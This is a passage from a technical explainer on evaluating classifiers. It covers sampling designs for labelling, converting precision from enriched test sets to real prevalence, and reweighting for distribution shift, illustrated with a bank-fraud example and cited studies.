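Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, studied the very low error rates typical of models in production. On one proprietary dataset of 342,035 cases, the model got 0.44% wrong. With 500 labels, proportional stratification by predicted class and model version was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, meaning that random sampling would need 2.6 times as many labels. Importance sampling, which sets each case's chance of selection by how likely the model is to be wrong about it, was 4.2 times as efficient. Combining the two, by sampling unevenly within each stratum, was 6.3 times as efficient. With 2,500 labels, the combination was no better than importance sampling alone (4.5 against 4.9, well within the noise). On a small breast-cancer dataset, where the scores were a poor guide to errors, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient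 than random sampling, but with strata added it was 65% more efficient than random sampling.

### Estimating recall on Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested score strata on their original problem, estimating how much harmful content a moderation system misses. They first simulated the task with 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity. A crude filter based on ten keywords caught 33% of the toxic comments, though its accuracy was nearly 95%. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic. The best stratified design estimated that share with up to half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst saved no labels. Strata with equal numbers of comments worked better than strata covering equal ranges of score, and using a pilot to allocate labels worked better than dividing them equally. Too many strata wasted labels, because each one needed its own pilot.

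They then went to Reddit and collected comments from six of its communities in December 2022. The harm in question was personal attacks. They trained a scoring model on attacks from a seventh community, so the model was working on unfamiliar material. They cut each community's comments into eight equal strata by score and labelled 50 from each. From these 400 labels they calculated how many it would take to estimate the share of attacks to within 20%:

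| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Labels, stratified | Labels, random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 1,033 | 1,401 | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 1,425 | 2,142 | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,078 | 2,455 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 1,488 | 2,567 | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2,477 | 3,556 | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 5,027 | 7,591 | 33% |

Savings of 15% to 42% are worth having, and smaller than in the simulation.

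The study also gives estimates of recall, from 10% for r/politics to 84% for r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds, because the text of removed comments wasn't available and Wei and colleagues counted every removal as justified. In r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic, the true figure may be much lower.

The published confidence intervals also seem too narrow. The 1.5% for r/legaladvice corresponds to six attacks in 400 labelled comments, and the paper gives it an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, a margin of 17% of the estimate. But by the paper's own calculation, even a margin of 20% would take about 5,000 labels. With 400, the interval should be more like 0.5% to 2.5%, and the one for recall about 75% to 94% instead of 81% to 86%. The ranking of the most and least thorough communities still holds with these wider intervals.

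### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

An evaluator can use automatic scores a second time, after the labels are in. If the sampled answers happen to have higher scores than the full set, the sample is probably a little too favourable, and the evaluator can adjust for it:

corrected estimate = sample average + b × (average score of all cases − average score of sampled cases)

The coefficient b sets the strength of the correction. Such methods, often called prediction-powered inference, have become popular for evaluating language models, where one model can cheaply grade thousands of another's answers and people check a few.

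Stratifying by score and correcting by score use the same information, so their gains may not add up. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much they overlap. They took datasets in which people had already judged every answer, revealed a quarter of the judgements and compared the resulting estimates with the full average. On three datasets of human preferences between responses, estimates without score strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than estimates with ten. Without score strata, a simple correction reduced the error by 5% to 38%, but with ten strata it changed the error by less than 1%. Even the best possible coefficients, which an evaluator could know only after labelling everything, reduced it by only 1% to 5% across all the data they examined.

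They then kept the strata and the estimator fixed and changed only the allocation, using the scores to guess where human judgements would vary most. They tested this Neyman-style rule on 19 question-answering systems, with people judging whether the cited evidence supported each answer. It reduced the error for 13 of the systems, with results ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, although people had accepted only 77% of the answers there. The bank runs the same risk if it trusts its model's confidence about unflagged payments without checking it.

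Although the score-based allocation gave better estimates for most individual systems, it didn't lead to better choices between them either. With 100 labels per system, it led to the wrong choice of best system 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a plain weighted average, as Fogliato and colleagues did for images.

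If an evaluator does intend to correct the estimate, the best strata change. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, worked this out for randomised trials in which a language model scores essays and people re-score a sample. After correction, sampling affects only the uncertainty that comes from the model's errors. Strata therefore help when those errors differ between strata, for example when the model scores short essays too high and long ones too low. The essays in a stratum don't need to be of similar quality. The Neyman rule then uses the spread of the errors instead of the spread of the scores.

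Many reported reductions in the number of labels needed combine gains from the choice of sample and the choice of estimator. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents a software library that keeps these choices separate, and tests it on 568 conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. An AI judge labelled 65.5% of them risky, and the experts 52.5%. Estimates from 100 expert labels and a correction based on the judge were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone would have been. Stratifying by subject area with Neyman allocation did best. The comparison was with a plain sample of 100, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a stratified sample would have achieved without the correction.

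Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum for the usual confidence intervals to be reliable. That is reasonable for their conversations, about half of which were risky. But a random sample of 50 of the bank's unflagged payments would have only about a 1% chance of including any fraud.

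## How are results from an enriched test set converted to real-life rates?

Suppose the bank draws 400 frauds and 400 legitimate payments at random from its database. The model flags 360 of the frauds and 4 of the legitimate payments, so its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Of the 364 payments it flagged, 360 are frauds, so its precision on the test set is 98.9%. But only 1 in 1,000 payments in the database is fraudulent, and at that prevalence the model's precision is about 8%.

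| Metric | On the enriched test set | At 1 fraud in 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls when precision falls. Accuracy rises because nearly all real payments are legitimate and the model classifies 99% of those correctly.

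### Which results carry over

Recall and the false-positive rate each depend on only one class, so changing the mix of the two classes leaves both the same, apart from sampling error. The ROC curve also stays the same, because it plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The precision-recall curve changes, because precision depends on the mix.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated 22 common metrics for a model at 10% and 1% prevalence, keeping recall and the false-positive rate fixed. Eleven of the metrics changed and the rest stayed the same. They then invented scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and used 99 copies of each negative to lower the prevalence to 1%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.866 both times, but average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.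 The lower figure is still good, because a random ranking would score about 0.01 at 1% prevalence, but readers couldn't tell this without knowing the prevalence.

When fraud is rare, most of the area under the ROC curve can come from false-positive rates at which nobody would run the system, as Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*. The bank's precision is already down to 8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the 99% of the area at higher rates doesn't matter to it.

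Enrichment also distorts calibration. Suppose the model gives some payments a 10% probability of fraud, and exactly 10% of such payments in the database are frauds. The bank's test set includes 40% of all frauds but only 0.04% of legitimate payments, which multiplies the odds of fraud by 999. About 99% of the test payments with that score will be frauds, so a perfectly calibrated model will appear to greatly underestimate the probability of fraud.

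The opposite problem arises when a model learns its probabilities from balanced data. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction, explains that these probabilities are wrong for the population, but an analyst who knows the true prevalence can correct them. The paper also notes that the prevalence has to come from another source, because the researchers chose the share of cases in their sample. For the bank, the correction means dividing the odds by 999, so a predicted probability of 90% becomes 0.9%.

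### Calculating precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Frauds make up a share π of all payments and the model flags a share r of them, so flagged frauds are πr of all payments. Legitimate payments make up 1 − π, and the model wrongly flags a share f of them. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With a prevalence of 0.001, a million payments include 1,000 frauds, of which the model catches 900. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments, or 9,990. Precision is 900 out of 10,890 flagged payments, or 8.3%, so the fraud team sees about 11 false alarms for every fraud the model catches.

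Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* recommends calculating precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, by combining the test's false positive and false negative rates with the true prevalence, rather than directly from such a study.

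### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

The formula is enough if the bank enriches only by class and draws at random within each class. But it may also have oversampled large frauds, payments from a small country or payments with high scores. The general method is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each sampled case in proportion to one divided by its inclusion probability. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard version in 1952. Their estimator of a total over the whole database is

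total = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled cases, qᵢ is the inclusion probability of case i, and yᵢ is the quantity to add up. To count false alarms, yᵢ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for anything else.

The estimator is right on average because weighting by 1/q cancels the sampling probability q. A payment contributes y/q when sampled and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution over many draws is q × y/q = y. This only works if q is above zero for every payment, because no weight can make up for a payment that could never have been sampled.

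If the database has a million payments, 1,000 of them are frauds. The bank drew 400 of these, so each has an inclusion probability of 0.4 and a weight of 2.5. It also drew 400 of the 999,000 legitimate payments, so each has a weight of 2,497.5. The 360 frauds the model caught count as 900, and the 4 false alarms count as 9,990. Precision is again 900 out of 10,890.

Suppose the bank had instead oversampled large frauds, taking all 200 of them and 200 of the 800 small ones. The model caught 196 of the large frauds and 164 of the small ones, which is still 360 out of 400, or 90%. Each large fraud has a weight of 1 and each small one a weight of 4, so the weighted recall is (196 + 656) / 1,000, or 85%. Recall needs this weighting when the test set is enriched by something that affects how easy a fraud is to catch, but not when it is enriched only by class.

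Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, measured the size of this error. They treated 116,761 respondents to a US drug-use survey as a complete population and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 from it, taking about a quarter of the people over 65 but only about 6% of those under 50. They trained models on each sample to predict illicit drug use, tested them on a held-out fifth, and compared the results with the models' performance on the whole population. Averages over 500 runs were:

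| Recall | Whole population | Test set, unweighted | Test set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.7% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| Random forest | 46.0% | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| Random forest, trained on balanced classes | 67.0% | 60.2% | 65.0% |

The weights removed nearly all of the error for logistic regression and about three-quarters of it for the two random forests. But the weighted estimates of the forests' area under the ROC curve were slightly further from the truth than the unweighted ones.

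When the number of sampled cases varies by chance, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose the bank saves each legitimate payment with a probability of about 1 in 2,500 as it arrives, and happens to save 420 instead of the expected 400. The weights then add up to about 1.05 million payments, although there were only a million, and the estimated accuracy is about 104%. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual remedy, the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known number of payments. It has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but it is often more accurate overall. Precision and recall avoid the problem because they are already ratios of two weighted totals.

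### Four false alarms

Each false alarm in the bank's test set stands for about 2,500 payments. With three false alarms instead of four, the estimated precision would have been 10.7%, and with five it would have been 6.7%.

The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable for such a small count. Here it gives a false-positive rate between 0.02% and 2%. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval instead, and Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.3% to 2.5%. Precision would be 23% at the low end of that range and 3.5% at the high end, so the fraud team could face anywhere from about three to about 28 false alarms per fraud caught. Uncertainty in recall has much less effect. Recall is probably between 87% and 93%, which moves precision only from 8.0% to 8.5%.

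Adding legitimate payments narrows the range. Here the false-positive rate is 1% in each test set:

| Legitimate payments tested | False alarms | Interval for false-positive rate | Precision at 1 fraud in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.3% to 2.5% | 3.5% to 23% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.7% to 1.4% | 6% to 11% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 7.6% to 9.1% |

A sample of 1,520 legitimate payments would measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, but precision could still be anywhere between about 6% and 15%. Precision depends on the relative error in the false-positive rate, and an error of half a point is half of the rate itself.

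A perfect result can be even more misleading. If the model had flagged none of the 400 legitimate payments, its precision on the test set would be 100%. But its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (the upper limit is roughly 3/n when none of n legitimate payments are flagged), and its precision in use could then be as low as 11%.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) gives a general bound on the uncertainty in precision. At any prevalence, the range of possible values for precision is no wider than the larger of two ratios: the margin of error for recall divided by recall, and the margin of error for the false-positive rate divided by that rate. For example, if recall is 60% give or take 6 points, and the false-positive rate is 0.1% give or take 0.01 points, both ratios are 0.1 and the range is at most 10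 points wide. If the margin on the false-positive rate grows to 0.05 points, the limit rises to 50 points. The actual range in that case is widest at a prevalence of about 0.14%, where it spans 31 points.

They also tested the common practice of discarding negative cases until the test set has the desired prevalence. They used an image classifier to find photos of agama lizards among the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, where 1 in 1,000 shows an agama. To estimate the precision-recall curve at a prevalence of 1%, they either kept every image and applied the formula, or randomly discarded nine-tenths of the images without agamas. They repeated the second method 30 times, and the curves varied considerably between draws even though each test set still had about 5,000 images.

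Brabec and colleagues conclude that evaluators should keep all the negatives and adjust the results. Two years earlier, two of them, Brabec and Machlica, wrote that a test set should resemble the true distribution as closely as possible and treated adjustment as a fallback. The later advice seems better, because a test set in real-life proportions is valuable mainly for its many legitimate payments, and a bank can include just as many in an enriched set.

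### Effective sample size

Unequal weights, like clustering, reduce a test set's effective sample size, the number of independent cases it is worth. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives an approximation:

effective size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the sample size. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey-weighting software, gives an equivalent form, n / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. The bank's 800 payments have an effective size of about 401. The 400 frauds represent only 0.1% of all payments, so they add almost nothing to an estimate about payments in general, such as accuracy.

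Wadekar and Reiter report a CV of 1.09 for the weights of the 38,813 respondents in one year of the drug-use survey. By the same calculation, the effective sample size is about 17,700. They still recommend using the weights, because the estimated recall of a model trained on that survey was 71% without them and 63% with them.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on another weighting package, points out. That assumption is badly wrong for the bank's precision, because a flagged payment's weight depends entirely on whether it is a fraud. For the 364 flagged payments, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 5, while calculating the variance of precision directly gives about 53. By either estimate, the flagged payments provide much less information about precision than their number suggests.

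If the bank mainly wants to know the model's precision, it can sample the model's alerts directly. A random sample of 400 alerts would give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. The model would have to process about 37,000 payments to produce that many alerts.

### Precision that didn't transfer

People often carry precision from one dataset to another as though it belonged to the model. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the resulting error in a case where they could check every answer. A program had scanned the prices of US stock-index futures for sudden jumps, in order to find the times of economic announcements. Official records showed which of the detected announcements had really happened. The program had run on three pools of candidate times, one for each kind of announcement:

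| Pool | Candidates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting days | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision in the first two pools gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third, while the formula gives 17.7%. The measured precision was 18.3%, so more than four in five of the inflation announcements recorded in the resulting dataset never happened.

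That agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than a forecast, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured in the third pool itself and calculated the 36% false-positive rate from the program's rule. The rate was so high because a bug made the program compare price moves over two minutes with the typical variation over one second.

The meeting-day pool could not have exposed the bug, because every candidate in it was real. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at high prevalence provides almost no evidence about performance at low prevalence. That is slightly too strong for the Fridays. The program flagged 11 of the 36 Fridays without an announcement, or 31%, and found 68% of the real announcements. With these two rates, the formula gives a forecast of 21% for the third pool, which is close to the true figure. But 36 cases were enough only because the false-positive rate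 was so high. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 36 would contain no false alarms about 70% of the time.

### Plotting precision over a range of prevalences

The bank may not know next year's fraud rate, and the rate will probably differ by country and by month. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale so that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are both easy to read. For the bank's model the curve would pass through these points:

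| Prevalence | Precision | Range if the false-positive rate is 0.3% to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 97% to 99.7% |
| 10% | 91% | 80% to 97% |
| 1% | 48% | 27% to 75% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 3.5% to 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.4% to 2.9% |

The range is narrow at 50%, where the bank ran its test, and widest around 1%. A bank that reports only the first row hides both the low precision and most of the uncertainty.

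Plotting the curves of two models together can show that which model is better depends on the prevalence. Brabec and colleagues demonstrated such reversals for the F1 score and for the area under the precision-recall curve, where they are more surprising because the area covers every threshold. They warn that a researcher could exploit these reversals by choosing a prevalence that favours a particular model.

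In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared a system they had built, which combined the scores of several detectors of AI-generated images, with the best single detector. On 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, both were right 94.7% of the time. The combined system had higher recall (96.0% against 90.1%) and a slightly higher F1 score (0.948 against 0.944), but it wrongly flagged 66 of the real faces, while the single detector wrongly flagged only 7.

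| Share of images that are AI-generated | Precision, single detector | Precision, combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| 1% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 11.4% | 1.4% |

The combined system has the higher F1 only when fakes make up more than about 47% of the images. At 1%, a stream of 10,000 images contains 100 fakes. The combined system would catch 96 of them with about 650 false alarms, and the single detector would catch 90 with about 70. Each additional fake the combined system catches therefore brings about 100 more false alarms. Few moderation teams would accept that, though a team looking for something very dangerous might.

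The single detector's 7 false alarms are also few, so its precision at 1% could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The combined system's range is about 10% to 16%, so the single detector still has the higher precision. However, Singh and colleagues ran both at a threshold of 0.5, and a stricter threshold would have reduced the combined system's false alarms but also lowered its recall.

### The assumption behind the conversion

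All these conversions change the prevalence and keep recall and the false-positive rate fixed. That is valid only if the test set has the same kinds of fraud, in the same proportions, as occur in use, and likewise for legitimate payments. Random sampling within each class makes the test set match the database in this way, up to sampling error, but not necessarily next year's payments.

The assumption may be least safe when prevalence changes a lot, because a large change usually has a cause, which may also affect recall. If fraud doubles because thieves have found a new trick, the additional frauds will all use it, and recall on them may be much lower than 90%. In Huang and colleagues' study, the program found 90% of the announcements on Federal Reserve days but only about two-thirds of the others, so recall changed along with prevalence.

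The precision figures for the image detectors also depend on this assumption. Singh and colleagues discovered late in their work that the real and generated faces in their test set had different JPEG compression settings, so a program could separate them by those settings alone. The detectors may have relied on traces of this difference. On a second set of 80 screenshots, none of the detectors was distinguishable from guessing, although the set is too small to show much more. The 56.5% is an estimate for a stream of images like those in the test set, and an ordinary website's images are probably quite different.

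The way researchers choose test cases can also break the assumption. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) describes tests of AI models that look for bad practices in the files programmers use to automate software builds. The benchmark has 855 positive and 855 negative examples, all of them cases where human reviewers agreed with an existing rule-based detector. That probably left out many of the hard cases. If so, the false-positive rate measured on the benchmark is probably lower than on ordinary files, and precision calculated from it for a lower prevalence will be too high.

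## Which biases in the source data can reweighting correct, and which can it not?

The prevalence formula corrects a test result for a change in how common fraud is, but the mix of fraud types can change too. Suppose 80% of the frauds in the bank's database happened on its website and 20% in its phone app. The model catches 90% of web fraud and 60% of app fraud, so its recall on the database is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If thieves are moving to the app and next year's frauds will be split evenly between the two, recall in deployment will be 75%.

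A larger or better stratified test set doesn't change this 9-point gap between the database and deployment:

| Frauds in the test set | Measured recall, random draw | Measured recall, stratified by channel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% ± 7.2 points | 84% ± 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 84% ± 2.3 points | 84% ± 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 84% ± 0.7 points | 84% ± 0.7 points |

The gap itself has two possible causes. Let sₖ be the share of the database's frauds that belong to stratum k, and rₖ the model's recall on them. Let dₖ and ρₖ be the same two quantities in deployment. Then

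source recall − deployment recall = Σ (sₖ − dₖ) rₖ + Σ dₖ (rₖ − ρₖ)

The sum containing sₖ − dₖ is the effect of a different mix of frauds, and the sum containing rₖ − ρₖ is the effect of the model catching a different share of the same kind of fraud. Reweighting replaces sₖ with dₖ, which removes the first effect and leaves the second unchanged. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar split to diagnose drops in model performance, then searches for subgroups with especially large drops, which an average can hide.

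### Three conditions

Reweighting gives the true deployment recall if three conditions hold:

- Known shares: the bank knows how much of the deployment fraud each stratum will make up.
- Coverage: every kind of fraud in deployment has some chance of being in the database.
- Exchangeability within strata: the database's frauds in a stratum behave like deployment frauds in the same stratum, so the model catches the same share of them.

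An enriched test set meets all three with respect to the database, but nothing guarantees any of them with respect to next year's payments.

Survey researchers have the same problem with online panels, whose members choose to join. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) takes the conditions from causal inference, where they are called composition, positivity and exchangeability. Random selection with full response satisfies them on average, but with volunteers the researcher has to assume they hold.

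Mercer's example of successful adjustment is a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. The respondents were 93% male and only 1% were 65 or older, but after adjustment the poll came closer to the national vote than the average of other polls on Pollster.com. The researchers took the shares of different kinds of voter from the 2008 exit poll. They had 345,000 respondents, so even the 65-and-older group had about 3,400 people. They had also asked which party people identified with, which predicts votes so well that a young male Democrat with an Xbox probably votes much like one without. Mercer notes that population figures on party are not usually available, and that demographic variables alone are probably not enough.

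### Four versions of next year's fraud

In each of these cases, a proportional test set gives a recall of 84%.

| Next year's frauds | Model catches, web | Model catches, app | True recall | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% web, 20% app | 90% | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% web, 50% app | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% web, 50% app | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| 40% web, 40% app, 20% a new channel | 90% | 60% | 60% to 80% | No single figure |

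If next year's frauds are like those in the database, a test set stratified in the database's proportions gives the right recall. Of 1,000 frauds in the test set, 800 are from the web and 200 are from the app. The model catches 720 of the web frauds and 120 of the app frauds, so its recall is 84%.

If only the mix changes, the bank can reweight the same test set. Each web fraud gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each app fraud 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The caught frauds then count as 450 + 300 = 750 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 75%. The margin of error grows from 2.1 points to 3.6, because 200 app frauds now supply half of the estimate. Drawing 500 frauds from each channel would reduce the margin to 2.5 points.

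This depends on the shares being right. Every 10 percentage points of error in the app's share moves the estimate by 3 points. They also have to be shares of frauds, not of payments, and the bank knows much more about its payments than about its future frauds.

Now suppose thieves who use the app also change their methods, so that the model catches only 40% of app fraud after deployment. True recall is 65%, but the database and the weights are the same as before, so reweighting still gives 75%. The unweighted test result is 19 points too high. Reweighting removes the 9 points that come from the mix of frauds, but not the 10 that come from the model's worse performance on app fraud. Testing on more of the database's app frauds wouldn't reveal the error, because the model catches 60% of those.

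### When a stratum is missing

In the last case, the bank has launched an instant-transfer service that will account for 20% of next year's frauds, and the database contains none of them. If u is the model's unknown recall on instant transfers, then

recall = 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × u = 60% + 0.2u

Since u must be between 0% and 100%, recall is between 60% and 80%. The range is as wide as the missing stratum's share of fraud, and sampling more web and app frauds doesn't narrow it. The range assumes exchangeability for web and app. If the model catches only 40% of app fraud in use, the correct range is 52% to 72%.

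Economists call a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces formal work on the idea to Charles Manski in 1989. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that the statistician William Cochran had already used worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. They are too wide if half the answers are missing, but a missing channel with 3% of the bank's fraud would add only 3 points of uncertainty, which the bank could easily accept.

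A common alternative is to drop the missing channel and rescale the others to add up to 100%, which gives 60/0.8 = 75%. This is the right recall for web and app fraud. Using it for all fraud assumes that the model also catches 75% of instant-transfer fraud, and the bank has no evidence for that. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) likewise explains that researchers studying medical effects often restrict their analysis to the people their sample represents well, but the effect in those people can differ from the effect in everyone.

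A few labelled cases from the new channel can narrow the range considerably. If the bank investigates 20 instant-transfer frauds and the model caught 12 of them, the 95% interval for u is 36% to 81%, and the range for overall recall shrinks from 20 points to about 9, ignoring sampling error in the other channels. If the bank has only two cases and the model caught both, reweighting would give an overall recall of 80%, but the interval for u would be 16% to 100%, so the bank may as well treat the stratum as missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) provides a way to calculate when to do this for treatment effects. It applies worst-case bounds to the part of the population with too little data, and sets the cutoff to balance the width of those bounds against the sampling error from keeping thin groups in.

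A stratum can also be empty in a test set by chance. The database may contain frauds from that stratum that the draw missed, in which case a larger or enriched test set will include some. But if the bank recorded only web and app payments, no draw from the database will include frauds made through other channels. *Positivity* (2022) calls the first case a stochastic violation and the second a deterministic one, and shows a table of data whose empty cells fit either explanation. To tell which one applies, the bank has to know how the database was compiled.

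### The mix of questions in a benchmark

Language-model scores depend on the mix of questions in the same way. Suppose model A answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 80% and 65%. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy, A leads by 82% to 77%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, B leads by 72.5% to 70%.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question in 25 popular benchmarks a difficulty between 0 and 1, based on how models of varying ability did on it. A benchmark is then a distribution over difficulty, and a model's score is its success rate averaged over that distribution. The paper compares a benchmark with the mix of difficulties a user cares about by calculating how far, on average, questions would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the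 other. It proves that the error from using the benchmark to estimate the gap between two models' scores on the user's mix is at most this distance times L, the fastest rate at which the gap between their success rates changes with difficulty.

MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, is at a distance of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. If the difference between two models changes at a rate of no more than 30 points over the whole difficulty scale, the benchmark can distort that difference by up to about 5 points. A model that leads by more than that under an even spread will also lead on the benchmark, but a smaller lead could reverse. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at a distance of 0.10 or more.

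Eight benchmarks also had a gap with no questions covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the largest gap covered 18% of the scale. A model could improve greatly on questions of that difficulty without any change in its score, and repeating the test would not reveal the improvement. As with the bank's instant transfers, the remedy was to add new cases. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps and had people check the results.

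As Sun and colleagues say, the even spread is only a default for people who don't know what questions their model will face. Reweighting a benchmark by difficulty also assumes that its questions are exchangeable with users' questions of the same difficulty. That is doubtful for competition problems, since a model can do well on those and badly on equally hard questions about a company's accounts.

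### Estimates without new labels

The bank sees next month's payments immediately but learns only later which ones were fraudulent. Two common assumptions, each treating one part of the data as fixed, let it estimate some things from the unlabelled payments.

The prevalence formula assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class changes but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In an outbreak many more people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift is exchangeability with the classes as strata, and coverage requires every class in deployment to appear in the source data. The bank can estimate the new class shares from how often the model flags payments.

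The denominator of the precision formula, πr + (1 − π)f, is the share of all payments that the model flags. Solving for the prevalence π gives

π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the model has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 1%. When 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it flags 1.08% of payments. If it flags 1.83% one month, prevalence has risen to (1.83 − 1)/(84 − 1) = 1%, and precision has risen from about 8% to 46%. The method fails if recall equals the false-positive rate, because the model then flags fraudulent and legitimate payments equally often. Lipton and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes, and learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966.

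Estimating the prevalence of a rare class requires a very precise false-positive rate, f. If the bank measured f on 40,000 legitimate payments and got an interval of 0.9% to 1.1%, prevalence is between about 0.9% and 1.1%. If it measured f on 400 payments and got an interval of 0.3% to 2.5%, prevalence could be anything from zero to 1.8%.

The assumption can also be wrong. Suppose fraud stayed at 1 in 1,000, but a holiday sale made more legitimate purchases look suspicious and raised the false-positive rate to 1.75%. The model would flag the same 1.83% of payments, but its precision would be under 5% instead of 46%.

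In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimate class shares from the model's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. Their procedure starts with the class shares in the training data, adjusts each prediction to the current estimate, takes the average adjusted probability as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then applied them to sets with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7% on average and the method based on flagged cases estimated 18.1%. Correcting the predictions with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. Label shift held by design, so the remaining error came from the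 networks' imperfect probabilities. An error of 5 points is tolerable at a true share of 10% but would be too large if the true share were 0.1%.

Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the mix of inputs changes but cases with the same inputs still have the same chance of being fraudulent. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that when a statistical model is only an approximation, the best weight for each observed case in large samples is the density of its inputs in the population divided by their density in the sample. He used these weights to fit models, but they also work for testing them.

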